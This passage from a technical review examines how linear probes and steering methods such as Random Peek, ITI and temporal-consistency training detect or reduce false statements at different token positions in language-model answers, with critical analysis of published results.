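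Still, entropy often rises with the risk of error. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B background passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too, although its training data contained no such passages. But on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, probes on Llama-2-7B had a very high AUROC even in early layers, probably because they detected yes-no questions, which allow fewer different answers. A probe that uses only the prompt can easily score well through such shortcuts.

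Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did with complete answers, would rule out such shortcuts.

### When the order of the positions changes

The advantage of reading later depends on the probe. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, add a few trainable vectors to the model's input, usually at the beginning, and train them together with a linear probe. The language model's weights stay the same, but the added vectors change the activations at every later position. In effect, training produces an instruction that makes information about correctness easier to read.

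They tested the method on three sizes of Qwen3, with TriviaQA, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions). At the end of the answer, the prompt embeddings raised the largest model's AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868 on TriviaQA, from 0.704 to 0.783 on GSM8K and from 0.737 to 0.838 on MedQA. When they used the method before the answer began, in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset it beat an ordinary linear probe that read the end of the answer.

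This result is striking for GSM8K, where the prompt asks the model to solve the problem step by step and the probe has to predict the outcome before any of those steps exist. It suggests that ordinary linear probes miss much of the information about risk in the prompt. It doesn't show that the early position is better, because it compares a stronger method at an early position with a weaker one at a late position. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for a Gemma model on two of the datasets and tested them on the third, AUROC at the end of the answer fell to between 0.51 and 0.63 for both methods. Such probes may have learned which questions in a particular dataset are hard.

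Adding vectors to the input also changes what the model writes, so monitoring an answer without altering it requires processing the prompt a second time.

An informal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which an independent researcher posted online in 2026, appears to show a much sharper change between positions, but its results at the two positions aren't directly comparable. A probe on the prompt alone, from an earlier stage of the project, used activations from all layers and had an AUROC of 0.462, slightly worse than guessing. A probe at the start of the answer used layer 15, was trained on the average of the first three generated tokens, and reached about 0.95.

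The researcher also discarded answers that opened with filler such as "The" or "Well", so the first generated token was always the start of the answer itself. This makes the 0.95 comparable to the exact-answer results of Orgad and colleagues, not to a reading before the answer. The researcher labelled correctness from the first three tokens, so a correct answer that took longer could count as wrong. This probably had a limited effect, since the new labels agreed with the old ones in 1,675 of 1,800 longer answers checked. The 0.462 is harder to believe, because several more careful experiments found a usable signal at the end of the prompt, and a score below 0.5 more likely reflects a flaw in that attempt than a lack of information.

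### One fixed probe at every position

Orgad and colleagues, like Kossen and colleagues, trained a new probe for each position. Their results show how much a linear probe can extract at each position when trained on data from that position. A probe trained only on complete answers has no data from the middle of an answer, where the signal may lie along a different direction from the one it learned.

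Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly. They split each statement into a pre-actualized part, such as "The city of Riga is in", and an actualized part, such as "Latvia", which makes the statement true or false. They then took probes trained on the last token of complete statements and applied them to every token.

One of these was a mean-difference probe that could abstain. The researchers used held-back statements to find the score ranges typical of true and false statements, and the probe gave no label to a token whose score fell outside both. On an unfinished statement, it should have abstained until the country appeared. Instead, in examples from Llama-3-8B, it labelled words such as "the", "city" and "of" with high confidence.

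These labels are wrong for both of the first two targets. "The city of" states nothing, so it can't already be false. The labels aren't sensible forecasts either, because a script chose the countries. Among the affirmative statements about real cities, 1,392 were true and 1,358 false, so before the country appears, q is about 0.49 for every statement, and there is no information yet to justify a confident label either way.

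The probe's label could also change after the claim was complete. In one example, a longer message contained a false statement and ended with a question. The probe correctly labelled the statement false at its full stop, then gave a score of 0.95, meaning true, at the question mark, even though no new fact had appeared in between. A monitor that reads only the last token of a message would have missed the falsehood.

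Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared two ways of classifying a statement across 16 models and three datasets. One used only the last token, and the other used whichever token had the highest score for any class. Every probe trained on last tokens did worse with the second method, and the probes that had learned only the classes "true" and "false" did substantially worse. This is good evidence that a probe trained on complete answers can give misleading scores in the middle of a sentence. The size of the drop may not carry over to real answers, because the statements came from templates and one bad token can decide the result when only the highest score counts.

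One problem is that a two-class probe can't indicate that nothing has been claimed. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model's activations contain evidence on both sides, that the probe can't read them, or that the statement is unfinished. The same weakness appeared with complete statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wanted these labelled as neither true nor false, but two-class probes often classified them as one or the other with high confidence.

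The direction that a probe learns from complete statements may nevertheless be related to the model's choice of the next word. In a steering experiment, the researchers added truth directions to the activations at the last token before the actualized part, and compared the effect on the correct continuation with the effect on a random sequence of the same length. The difference was 0.155 standard deviations for the mean-difference direction and 0.439 for a direction from their own method, which trains on all the tokens of a statement. But a direction that merely made plausible countries more likely would also pass this test, so a better test would compare the correct country with a wrong one.

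Their method, sAwMIL, was the only one that performed about equally well with the last token and with all tokens. It learns separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither", and during training only tokens in the actualized part can count as examples of a class. In the examples from Llama-3-8B, its "true" and "false" detectors did not activate until the country appeared. A probe meant to detect whether the prefix already states something false should behave this way. To achieve this, the researchers had to mark where each claim becomes true or false, which is simple when every sentence follows a template but much harder when a model writes freely.

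## Training on randomly shortened answers

Random Peek, a technique from *Truth Forest*, cuts each training answer off at a random point and keeps the label of the full answer. This lets researchers train a probe on partial answers without marking where each claim becomes true or false. Chen and colleagues designed Random Peek to improve inference-time intervention (ITI), a steering method, so nearly all the evidence for it is about what a steered model writes rather than how well a probe detects falsehoods.

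### Steering with complete-answer probes

ITI starts with probes that Li and colleagues trained on complete TruthfulQA answers, one for each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 attention heads. They selected the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate on held-out answers. Many of the other probes did no better than guessing, and steering every head at once gave worse results than steering only the selected ones.

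While the model writes, the software adds a fixed vector to the output x of each selected head:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is a direction of length 1 that points from false answers towards true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. Li and colleagues chose α = 15, which moves each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations. The software adds the same vector at every generated token, whether or not the model is about to make a mistake.

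The vector comes from the ends of complete answers but acts on every position of an unfinished one, so a direction that separates true from false at the end of an answer might have a quite different effect at the third word.

The main score for written answers on TruthfulQA is True*Informative, the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. This is not the same as the share of answers that are both true and informative. Suppose a model replies "I have no comment" to half the questions and answers the rest with confident falsehoods. The first half count as true and the second half as informative, so the model scores 25%, although none of its answers is both.

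Li and colleagues tried several steering directions θ on LLaMA-7B. The model scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probes' weights, and 42.3% with the mean difference, which they used in their other experiments.

### Random Peek, step by step

For each question and answer in the training set, Chen and colleagues do the following:

1. Draw a cutoff at random, with every length from one token to the whole answer equally likely.
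2. Keep the question and the answer up to the cutoff, and discard the rest.
3. Run the model on this text and store each head's output at the last remaining token.
4. Give the stored outputs the label of the full answer.

The false answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" might therefore contribute the prefix "The capital of", with the label "false". Each answer gives one example, so the training set is no larger, but most examples are now unfinished answers. Ranking and steering the heads then work as in ITI. The best output a probe can give for a prefix is the share of true answers among the training answers that begin with it. This share is 1 − q_t for the people who wrote the answers.

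Chen and colleagues give two reasons for not always reading the last token. A fixed position may be a poor place to look for a feature, and once the answer is complete, the probe evaluates one particular response instead of the question.

Random Peek doesn't remove every mismatch. Chen and colleagues collected activations while the model saw only a question and an answer, but when the model wrote its own answers, its prompt also included instructions and six sample questions and answers. Since activations depend on all the earlier text, the directions still came from a different context than generation.

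*Truth Forest* also has a second component, orthogonal probes. For each head, Chen and colleagues train three probes one after another and add a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ |θ_i · θ_j|

The sum runs over all pairs of probes. The penalty is zero when the directions are at right angles, so each new probe has to separate true from false in a way the earlier ones did not. For steering, the three directions are combined with weights e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻³, or about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. If they are exactly at right angles, the combination has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the first direction, so adding the other two changes the steering direction only modestly.

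### Why accuracy can't exceed 75% in a simple case

Suppose every question in a training set has one true and one false answer, each ten tokens long, and the two answers first differ at the sixth token. Random Peek picks cutoffs uniformly at random from one to ten tokens.

Half of the shortened answers then end before the difference. The true and false versions of these contain the same words, so they give the same activations, and no probe can get more than 50% of them right. Even if the probe is perfect on all the others, its accuracy is

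0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75%

If a true and a false answer each have L tokens and first differ at token d, a probe's accuracy on randomly shortened versions can be at most 1 − (d − 1)/(2L). This limit is 100% when the first tokens differ and 55% when only the last of ten does. A probe with 75% accuracy on shortened answers could therefore be as accurate as possible, while the probe that Li and colleagues measured at 83.3% on complete answers made real errors.

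The identical prefixes still train the probe to stay neutral until the answers diverge. When the same activations appear once with each label, their combined logistic loss is −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5. A probe trained only on complete answers gets no such training, which helps explain why Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad saw confident labels on words such as "the" and "city".

With mean differences, the identical prefixes cancel out. Let θ_z be the mean difference at cutoff z, before rescaling to length 1. On average, Random Peek gives

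θ = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_10) / 10 = (θ_6 + θ_7 + … + θ_10) / 10

because θ_1 to θ_5 are zero. ITI uses θ_10 alone. If the five remaining directions are similar, their average should work at all five positions. If they point in very different directions, the average is a compromise that may not work well anywhere. Random Peek finds the average in either case, so using it doesn't guarantee a direction that stays valid as the answer grows.

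Random Peek also changes which heads score well. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is cut at a random token. A head that separates true from false at every token from the sixth onwards reaches 75% accuracy, while one that does so only at the tenth reaches 55%, because it is at chance on the other nine. Both would score 100% if read only at the last token. Random Peek therefore ranks heads higher when they carry the signal through more of the answer, which is a good reason to expect it to help during generation.

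True and false answers to real TruthfulQA questions are less neatly paired and can differ starting with the first word. This raises the maximum accuracy a probe can reach, but it also gives the probe clues other than truth to learn.

### Results on LLaMA-7B

The table shows the results on LLaMA-7B. The last column is the share of informative answers, found by dividing True*Informative by True.

| Direction | Training position | True (%) | True*Informative (%) | Informative (%) |
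|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.6 | 29.6 | 97 |
| Single probe | Last token | 35.4 | 34.1 | 96 |
| Orthogonal probes | Last token | 38.4 | 36.7 | 96 |
| Single probe | Random Peek | 54.2 | 49.7 | 92 |
| Orthogonal probes | Random Peek | 55.0 | 50.2 | 91 |
| Mean difference | Last token | 45.4 | 42.1 | 93 |
| Mean difference | Random Peek | 77.2 | 63.2 | 82 |

Random Peek accounts for most of the improvement. Using it instead of reading the last token raised True*Informative by about 16 points for a single probe and 21 points for mean differences. Chen and colleagues don't say which direction they used when testing Random Peek alone, but it appears to be a single probe. Adding orthogonal probes to Random Peek raised the score by only another half a point.

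The scores are averages of four runs. The units of the standard deviations are unclear, but the 21-point difference is much larger than either deviation even if they are fractions, which would make them 6.3 points for last-token mean differences and 3.9 points for Random Peek.

Some of that difference could come from stronger steering. Chen and colleagues measured how much each method changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary web text, using KL divergence, where 0 means no change. With mean differences, the divergence was 0.36 for Random Peek and 0.28 for last-token reading. Stronger steering doesn't explain the results for probe directions, because orthogonal probes with Random Peek had a divergence of 0.05, slightly below the 0.06 for a single last-token probe.

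Random Peek's gains were much smaller when the model only had to rank supplied answers. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 29.0% to 31.3% with mean differences, and from 26.8% to 28.7% with a single probe. Most of the benefit is therefore in the answers the model writes, which automated judges score.

The advantage over ITI is also less clear on other models. Chen and colleagues raised Alpaca's True*Informative score by 30 points, from 40.7% to 70.5%, and that of Vicuna, another early chat model, by 23 points, from 55.4% to 78.8%. Li and colleagues had already gained 33 points on Alpaca and 23 on Vicuna with last-token mean differences. This comparison is rough because the two papers have different starting scores and Chen and colleagues used orthogonal probes here. *Truth Forest* changed Vicuna's predictions on other text much less, with a KL divergence of 0.54 instead of 1.41. Still, the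 21-point advantage on LLaMA-7B is the largest in either paper and may not be typical.

### Steering is indirect evidence about detection

Chen and colleagues conclude that Random Peek makes truth directions generalise across all positions in an answer. If so, a probe trained this way should stay reliable during generation, but they don't report detection accuracy by position. A direct test would compare the AUROC of a last-token probe and a Random Peek probe on held-out prefixes of each length.

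ITI adds its vector at every token, so a direction that had a useful effect only at the end of an answer would act too late to change what the model writes. Better steering therefore suggests that the Random Peek directions affect truthfulness in the middle of answers. It doesn't show that they detect falsehood there, because a direction can be good for steering and poor for detection, or the reverse.

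Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used a family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Σ describes how activations vary among true answers and among false ones, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction accounts for that variation, which helps it classify answers. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference between the two groups' means. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more.

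They tested truthfulness, using TruthfulQA answers, and sentiment, using restaurant and business reviews. The best detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, the best detector steered only 21–64% as strongly as the mean difference, so switching from the best detector to the mean difference would improve steering and worsen detection. Similarly, Marks and Tegmark's plausibility direction steered well but classified poorly.

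A probe can also detect a property without providing a direction that steers the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly. It tests seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the weights of a correctness probe and the difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. None consistently changed how often the model answered held-out questions correctly, although the evaluations were small.

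The size of the intervention is another reason for caution, because a shift of 15 standard deviations takes a head's output far outside its usual range. A detector has to classify the small differences that occur naturally. A shift that large along a direction could push the model towards careful answers even if the direction doesn't separate true prefixes from false ones.

Random Peek also changes both the selected heads and the steering directions, so the results don't show which change helped. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the choice of heads can matter a great deal. It kept last-token reading and mean-difference vectors, but selected and weighted the heads with a more complex classifier. On LLaMA-7B, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 27.4% with ITI's heads to 34.3% with REAL's. Random Peek might owe much of its gain to better head selection. An experimenter could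 check by steering the heads from one method with the directions from the other.

### How different are the selected heads?

Chen and colleagues compared the 48 best heads under last-token reading with the 48 best under Random Peek. The two lists shared 19 heads (39.58%), while two random selections of 48 from 1,024 heads would share about two (5%). Chen and colleagues present the difference between the lists as the first proof of a generation-discrimination gap inside a model.

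This conclusion is too strong, because in both cases the model processed full or partial answers that people had written, rather than generating its own. The overlap can show only that different heads are useful at different positions.

Even that is uncertain without knowing how much the list would change if the researchers repeated the method on another random split of the data. With half of TruthfulQA set aside for testing and a fifth of the rest for validation, each ranking is based on roughly 590 answers. At that sample size, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If dozens of heads have similar accuracy, chance will decide which of them make the top 48.

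Some evidence suggests that many heads are nearly interchangeable. In *HalluTracer* (2026), detectors using a randomly chosen head came within 0.7 percentage points of those using the top-ranked head in all nine conditions. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) examined all 960 heads of DeepSeek-7B-Chat for information about whether the model's confidence matched its correctness, and found that the 48 best heads held only 15.8% of the total signal. Zhan and colleagues found very little overlap between their heads and ITI's in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although both methods read the last token, so low overlap can arise without any change in token position.

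Chen and colleagues do provide a partial baseline. When they kept the reading position the same but ranked heads by the second orthogonal probe instead of the first, the overlap was about 60% for last-token reading and 52% for Random Peek. Changing the position reduced the overlap further, to 40%. Li and colleagues also found that only a small portion of LLaMA-7B's heads stood out, which would make the ranking more stable than in a model where the signal is spread evenly. Position probably has some effect on which heads are useful, but a second probe trained to differ from the first is a poor substitute for a repeated run.

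### Answers that become "I have no comment"

Because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true, steering can raise the truthfulness score by making the model refuse to answer. Li and colleagues found that the model gave this reply more often as they increased the steering strength, α. *Steering When Necessary* (2025), which uses a related method on Llama 2-7B-Chat, also found that truthfulness rose and informativeness fell when more heads were steered or the steering was stronger.

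The abstract of *Truth Forest* gives only the truthfulness score for Llama-2-7B, which rose from 40.8% to 74.5%. True*Informative rose less, from 37.5% to 56.0%. These scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from 92% to 75% with steering.

The sample answers from Llama 2-Chat show how this happens. One group of questions gives misleading clues about people who share a first name with someone more famous. When asked about a political leader of Polish ancestry called Donald, the unsteered model answered "Donald Trump" and the steered model answered "I have no comment". At least ten of the 14 answers in this group that became true after steering changed to that reply. The prompt told the model to give it unless completely certain, so steering may have made the model follow that instruction more closely.

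Sadeghi and Becker observed something similar when they steered models towards "unknown" on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Refusals rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where the model's wrong answers varied between samples, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering corrected between 3% and 11% of the errors where the model could produce the right answer in other samples, and random directions did about as well.

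But refusals can't explain the whole advantage of Random Peek. With mean differences, 77.2% of its answers were true and about 18.1% were uninformative. Even if every uninformative answer was true, about 59.1% of the answers were both true and informative. Only 45.4% of the answers from last-token reading were true, so that share can't be higher than 45.4% there. Random Peek's share is therefore at least 13 points higher. The same calculation for single probes gives an advantage of at least 10 points.

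This calculation depends on the judges' verdicts, some of which look wrong. One question was to complete the title of an Alexander Payne film beginning with "Citizen". The steered model replied that *Citizen Kane* is a classic film directed by Orson Welles. This reply is listed as corrected, presumably because the statement is true, though it doesn't answer the question. Two replies listed as becoming incorrect after steering are identical to the replies before it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the judges are imperfect but found no bias towards any method.

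Steering doesn't always reduce informativeness much. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026), a method that adjusts the intervention as activations change raised True*Informative for Llama-3-8B by about 17%, while more than 96% of the answers remained informative.

### Clues in the opening words

A probe trained on shortened answers might learn how true answers tend to begin. For some TruthfulQA questions, the reference answer is "I have no comment". An answer cut off at "I have no" will therefore usually have the label "true", although it makes no claim about the world. Steering along a direction learned from such examples would make refusals more likely. True answers may also begin with a denial or a qualification more often than false ones, because the questions tend to elicit misconceptions.

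These clues are legitimate for a detector used on questions like those in TruthfulQA. If answers that open with a denial are more often true, then q_t is lower after such an opening, and a good forecast should reflect this. But if the questions or the writer change, the same opening may no longer be related to whether the answer is true.

Chen and colleagues ran one such test on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The model had to give the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 43.9% to 44.3%, a difference of about 14 questions if they used the same 3,610 as Li and colleagues. This gain is too small to be much evidence that the method generalises, though they describe it as a sign that it could.

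ITI did better in Li and colleagues' version of the test, where directions from the last tokens of TruthfulQA answers raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3%. The unsteered scores differ between the papers, so the false options or the set-up probably differed too. Neither test required the model to write an answer, and Random Peek might do better on one that did. But these results give no evidence that its large advantage extends beyond TruthfulQA.

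Paired answers with identical openings, as in the example with the 75% limit, would help because the opening would contain no information about the label. Any accuracy above 50% would then have to come from the part where the answers differ.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of Random Peek on newer models. Reading the last token remains common. Poulis and colleagues, for example, did so in 2026.

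ITI has had mixed results. Zhan and colleagues found that it lowered multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 38.6% to 36.7% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 39.5% to 30.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. They suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. With their own choice of heads, however, the same kind of vector raised accuracy to 42.1% and 45.6%. These models would be a good test for Random Peek, because whether steering improves their accuracy depends on which heads are chosen.

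Researchers can no longer replicate the original scores exactly, because OpenAI has withdrawn the models behind the judges. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of judge and prompt. For Llama 2-7B-Chat without steering, Chen and colleagues reported that 63.0% of answers were true, and their True*Informative score implies that 93% were informative. Zhan and colleagues, who used GPT-5-mini as the judge, reported corresponding figures of 33.3% and 5.3% for the same model. A new study would have to run both last-token reading and Random Peek and score them with the same judge.

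### Reading before any answer exists

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) presents a steering method that trains only on prompts, so it does not have to choose a position within the answer. Clark pairs prompts that differ in one word, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest", followed by the same text. The model processes both but writes nothing. Clark reads the activations at the last token of each prompt, although the paper's pseudocode averages over tokens.

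The two activation vectors have about 95% in common. If the model continued, it might answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris" after one prompt and "Berlin" after the other. Clark argues that the remaining difference between the vectors must contain information about which answer will follow. Training on a finished answer would instead tie the direction to one of many possible continuations.

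The argument works best for the first word of the answer. The model computes its probabilities for that word from the activations at the last prompt token, so if the probabilities differ, the activations must differ too. For later words, attention heads can attend directly to the word "dishonest", so the last prompt token doesn't need to carry all the information that makes the answers diverge. Clark acknowledges that some of this information may be stored at earlier tokens.

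AntiPaSTO trains an adapter instead of adding a fixed vector. The adapter rotates and rescales the main patterns in the model's weight matrices so that settings of +1 and −1 move the activations in opposite directions. Other parts of the training loss keep the text coherent and make the model's preferences change in a consistent order.

Clark trained the adapter on 800 pairs of prompts and tested it on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. The score, Steering F1, rises when answers change in the intended direction and falls when they change in the opposite direction or when answers to control questions unrelated to honesty change. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, compared with 4.5 for simple prompts and 13.0 for prompts written by another language model. But it also changed the answers to 47% of the control questions, which covered topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, compared with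 13% for simple prompts. Larger models often needed extra tuning, and Llama-3.1-8B scored only 9.4 even with it.

The experiment also involves a different kind of falsehood. Its prompts differ in whether they tell the model to be honest or dishonest, whereas TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model repeats misconceptions. A direction learned from the two prompts might represent willingness to deceive and fail to detect falsehoods that the model states by mistake.

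The result also doesn't show that the effect lasts as an answer grows. Clark measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the reply to each dilemma, so the test covered only the start of the answer, right next to the position used in training. Random Peek at least trains on activations from the middle of answers, and its main test requires the model to write complete answers.

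## Training on every token and raising alarms during generation

Random Peek trains on one prefix of each answer and discards the others. This saves little computation, because a single pass over a complete answer gives the activations at the end of every prefix. Researchers can instead train on all of these activations, either by giving every prefix the label of the finished answer or by marking the particular words that are false.

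### Predicting the final label from every prefix

Let y be 1 if the finished answer is false and 0 if it is true, and let p_t be the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that it will be false. The cross-entropy between a target r and a prediction p is

CE(r, p) = −r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p)

The simplest loss for an answer of T tokens compares every prediction with the final label:

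L = (1/T) Σ_t CE(y, p_t)

Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, call this direct cross-entropy. For a logistic-regression probe, it equals Random Peek's loss averaged over all the cutoffs that could have been drawn. Both methods therefore train toward the same probe, but direct cross-entropy avoids the randomness of sampling cutoffs.

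The labels are still noisy for early prefixes. Suppose a model is about to solve a sum, and its answer will be false with probability 0.4. Half the time it writes a good first step, which lowers the probability to 0.2, and half the time it writes a poor one, which raises it to 0.6. The final label is 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The probability after the first step also averages 0.4, but its variance is only 0.04. That probability would be a better training target, but it is unknown.

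Maystre and colleagues base their loss on this idea. As an earlier section explained, the true probability q_t must equal the average of q_(t+1) over the possible next tokens. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so averaging over next tokens gives

E[CE(q_(t+1), p_t)] = CE(E[q_(t+1)], p_t) = CE(q_t, p_t)

This is smallest when p_t = q_t, so the next probability leads to the same answer as the final label. Since q_(t+1) is unknown, they use the classifier's own next prediction in its place:

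L = CE(y, p_T) + Σ_(t<T) CE(p_(t+1), p_t)

Each update treats the target p_(t+1) as a fixed number, which pulls the earlier prediction towards the later one and not the reverse. Only the first term contains the label, so information about correctness enters at the end of the answer and spreads to earlier predictions over many updates. The method comes from temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique.

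In practice, Maystre and colleagues mix the two kinds of target. The target z_T after the last token is y, and the earlier ones are

z_t = λ z_(t+1) + (1 − λ) p_(t+1)

Suppose a false answer ends in "is Sydney." and the classifier predicts 0.9 after "Sydney" and 0.95 after the full stop. With λ = 0.5, the target is 1 after the full stop, 0.975 after "Sydney" and about 0.94 after "is". λ = 1 gives direct cross-entropy, and λ = 0 uses only the classifier's prediction at the next token. For classifying complete texts, λ values between 0.8 and 0.98 worked best.

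The method can also learn from fewer examples because it pools data. Maystre and colleagues analyse a random process that moves through several steps, each with W possible states, before ending in one of two outcomes. With many training sequences, the method's expected squared error for a state in the first step is 1/W that of direct estimation. Sequences that start in different states later pass through the same ones, so each helps to estimate the others. Text prefixes with different openings never become identical, so pooling works only if the network treats similar prefixes alike.

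### Results on text and school mathematics

Maystre and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, to classify texts from their first few tokens. The table shows accuracy on OHSUMED (medical abstracts in 23 categories) and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews).

| Training method | OHSUMED, 4 tokens (%) | OHSUMED, 16 tokens (%) | OHSUMED, all (%) | IMDB, 4 tokens (%) | IMDB, 16 tokens (%) | IMDB, all (%) |
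|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest class | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Last token only | 16.7 | 45.0 | 80.6 | 56.6 | 68.4 | 94.7 |
| Every prefix, direct | 30.5 | 65.5 | 81.1 | 63.5 | 74.7 | 94.4 |
| Every prefix, temporal consistency | 33.7 | 68.3 | 81.8 | 64.7 | 75.7 | 94.9 |

The classifier trained only on last tokens is the closest equivalent to a complete-answer probe. After four tokens of a medical abstract, it is barely more accurate than guessing, while a directly trained classifier is nearly twice as accurate with the same four tokens. Training on prefixes barely reduces accuracy on complete texts and sometimes improves it.

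Temporal consistency adds a smaller improvement. Across four datasets and three lengths, it beat direct training in 11 of 12 comparisons, by at most 5.7 percentage points. On OHSUMED, direct training needed a model about ten times larger to match it.

The mathematics experiment is closer to truth detection. Maystre and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B to sample 32 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem so that the classifier couldn't lower its training loss just by learning which problems were hard. After eight tokens of a solution, the classifier trained with temporal consistency reached an AUROC of almost 0.7, clearly better than with direct training.

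They used these early predictions to save computation. Instead of completing N solutions and choosing the best, they started 2N, stopped the less promising half after ten tokens, and completed the others. This took 23–33% fewer tokens for the same accuracy.

In all these experiments, training changed every weight in the language model. The mathematics classifier is a fine-tuned copy that processes the solution separately, so it can learn to keep information that the original model doesn't carry forward. A linear probe on a frozen model could use the same loss, but Maystre and colleagues didn't test one. The gain might be smaller, because a linear probe's error at one position would carry over into the training target for the position before it.

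### Labelling the false words

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues train probes to identify which names, dates, citations and other details in a long answer are false. They call these details entities, and the tokens of each entity a span.

The researchers prompted five models to write long, detailed answers about topics such as medicine, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then picked out the entities and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated, so some true but obscure details probably have the wrong label. Annotating one answer cost about $0.70. For the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, they trained the probes on about 25,000 answers, including short ones to TriviaQA questions.

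A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of the labels. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The annotation process caught 80.6% of them, but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it extracted. Random labelling errors in a test set tend to lower the AUROC of even a perfect probe. Systematic errors could raise it, because a probe that detects obscurity would score higher if the annotator tends to label obscure details as false.

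The linear probe gives every token i a score p_i, the estimated probability that it belongs to a hallucinated entity. Its training combines two losses. The token loss compares each score with a label y_i, which is 1 for every token in a hallucinated entity and 0 for all other tokens:

L_token = Σ_i w_i CE(y_i, p_i)

The weight w_i is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, since most tokens belong to no entity. A difficulty is that not every token in a false entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are. The span-maximum loss therefore uses only the highest score in each entity s:

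L_span = Σ_s CE(y_s, max_(i in s) p_i)

Suppose the three tokens of a false entity score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Their unweighted token losses add up to 4.7, and almost all of that comes from the first two tokens. The span-maximum loss is only 0.1, because one high score is enough. If the entity is true, the same scores give a span-maximum loss of 2.3, and the probe can reduce it only by scoring all three tokens low.

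The full probe loss is

L = (1 − ω) L_token + ω L_span

where ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At the start, the highest-scoring token in a span is largely a matter of chance, so the token loss gives the probe a better signal. The span-maximum loss later lets it concentrate on the most informative token. Once ω reaches 1, however, tokens outside entities drop out of the loss, and nothing penalises high scores on them any more. The earlier training should still keep most of them low.

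### How well the token probes work

Obeso and colleagues compared a linear probe and a LoRA probe with three measures of uncertainty. The LoRA probe is a linear probe with small trainable adapters in the layers below it. The first uncertainty measure, perplexity, is high when the model gave the chosen token a low probability. Token entropy is high when the probabilities for the next token are spread out. For semantic entropy, the researchers sampled ten new continuations from just before the entity and measured how much their meanings varied. HealthBench (medical questions) and MATH (mathematics problems) were not in the training data. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

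| Test set | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Unlike the uncertainty measures, the probes were trained on labelled data, but labels alone probably don't explain the probes' advantage. When the researchers asked the models whether individual sentences contained a hallucination, AUROC on long answers was only 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning the models on labelled sentences helped only marginally.

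The advantage is smaller on short answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. This test was also easier than ordinary use, because it included only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

On long answers, linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B trained only on short TriviaQA answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. People who want to monitor long answers therefore can't avoid the expensive annotation of long answers just by collecting more trivia questions.

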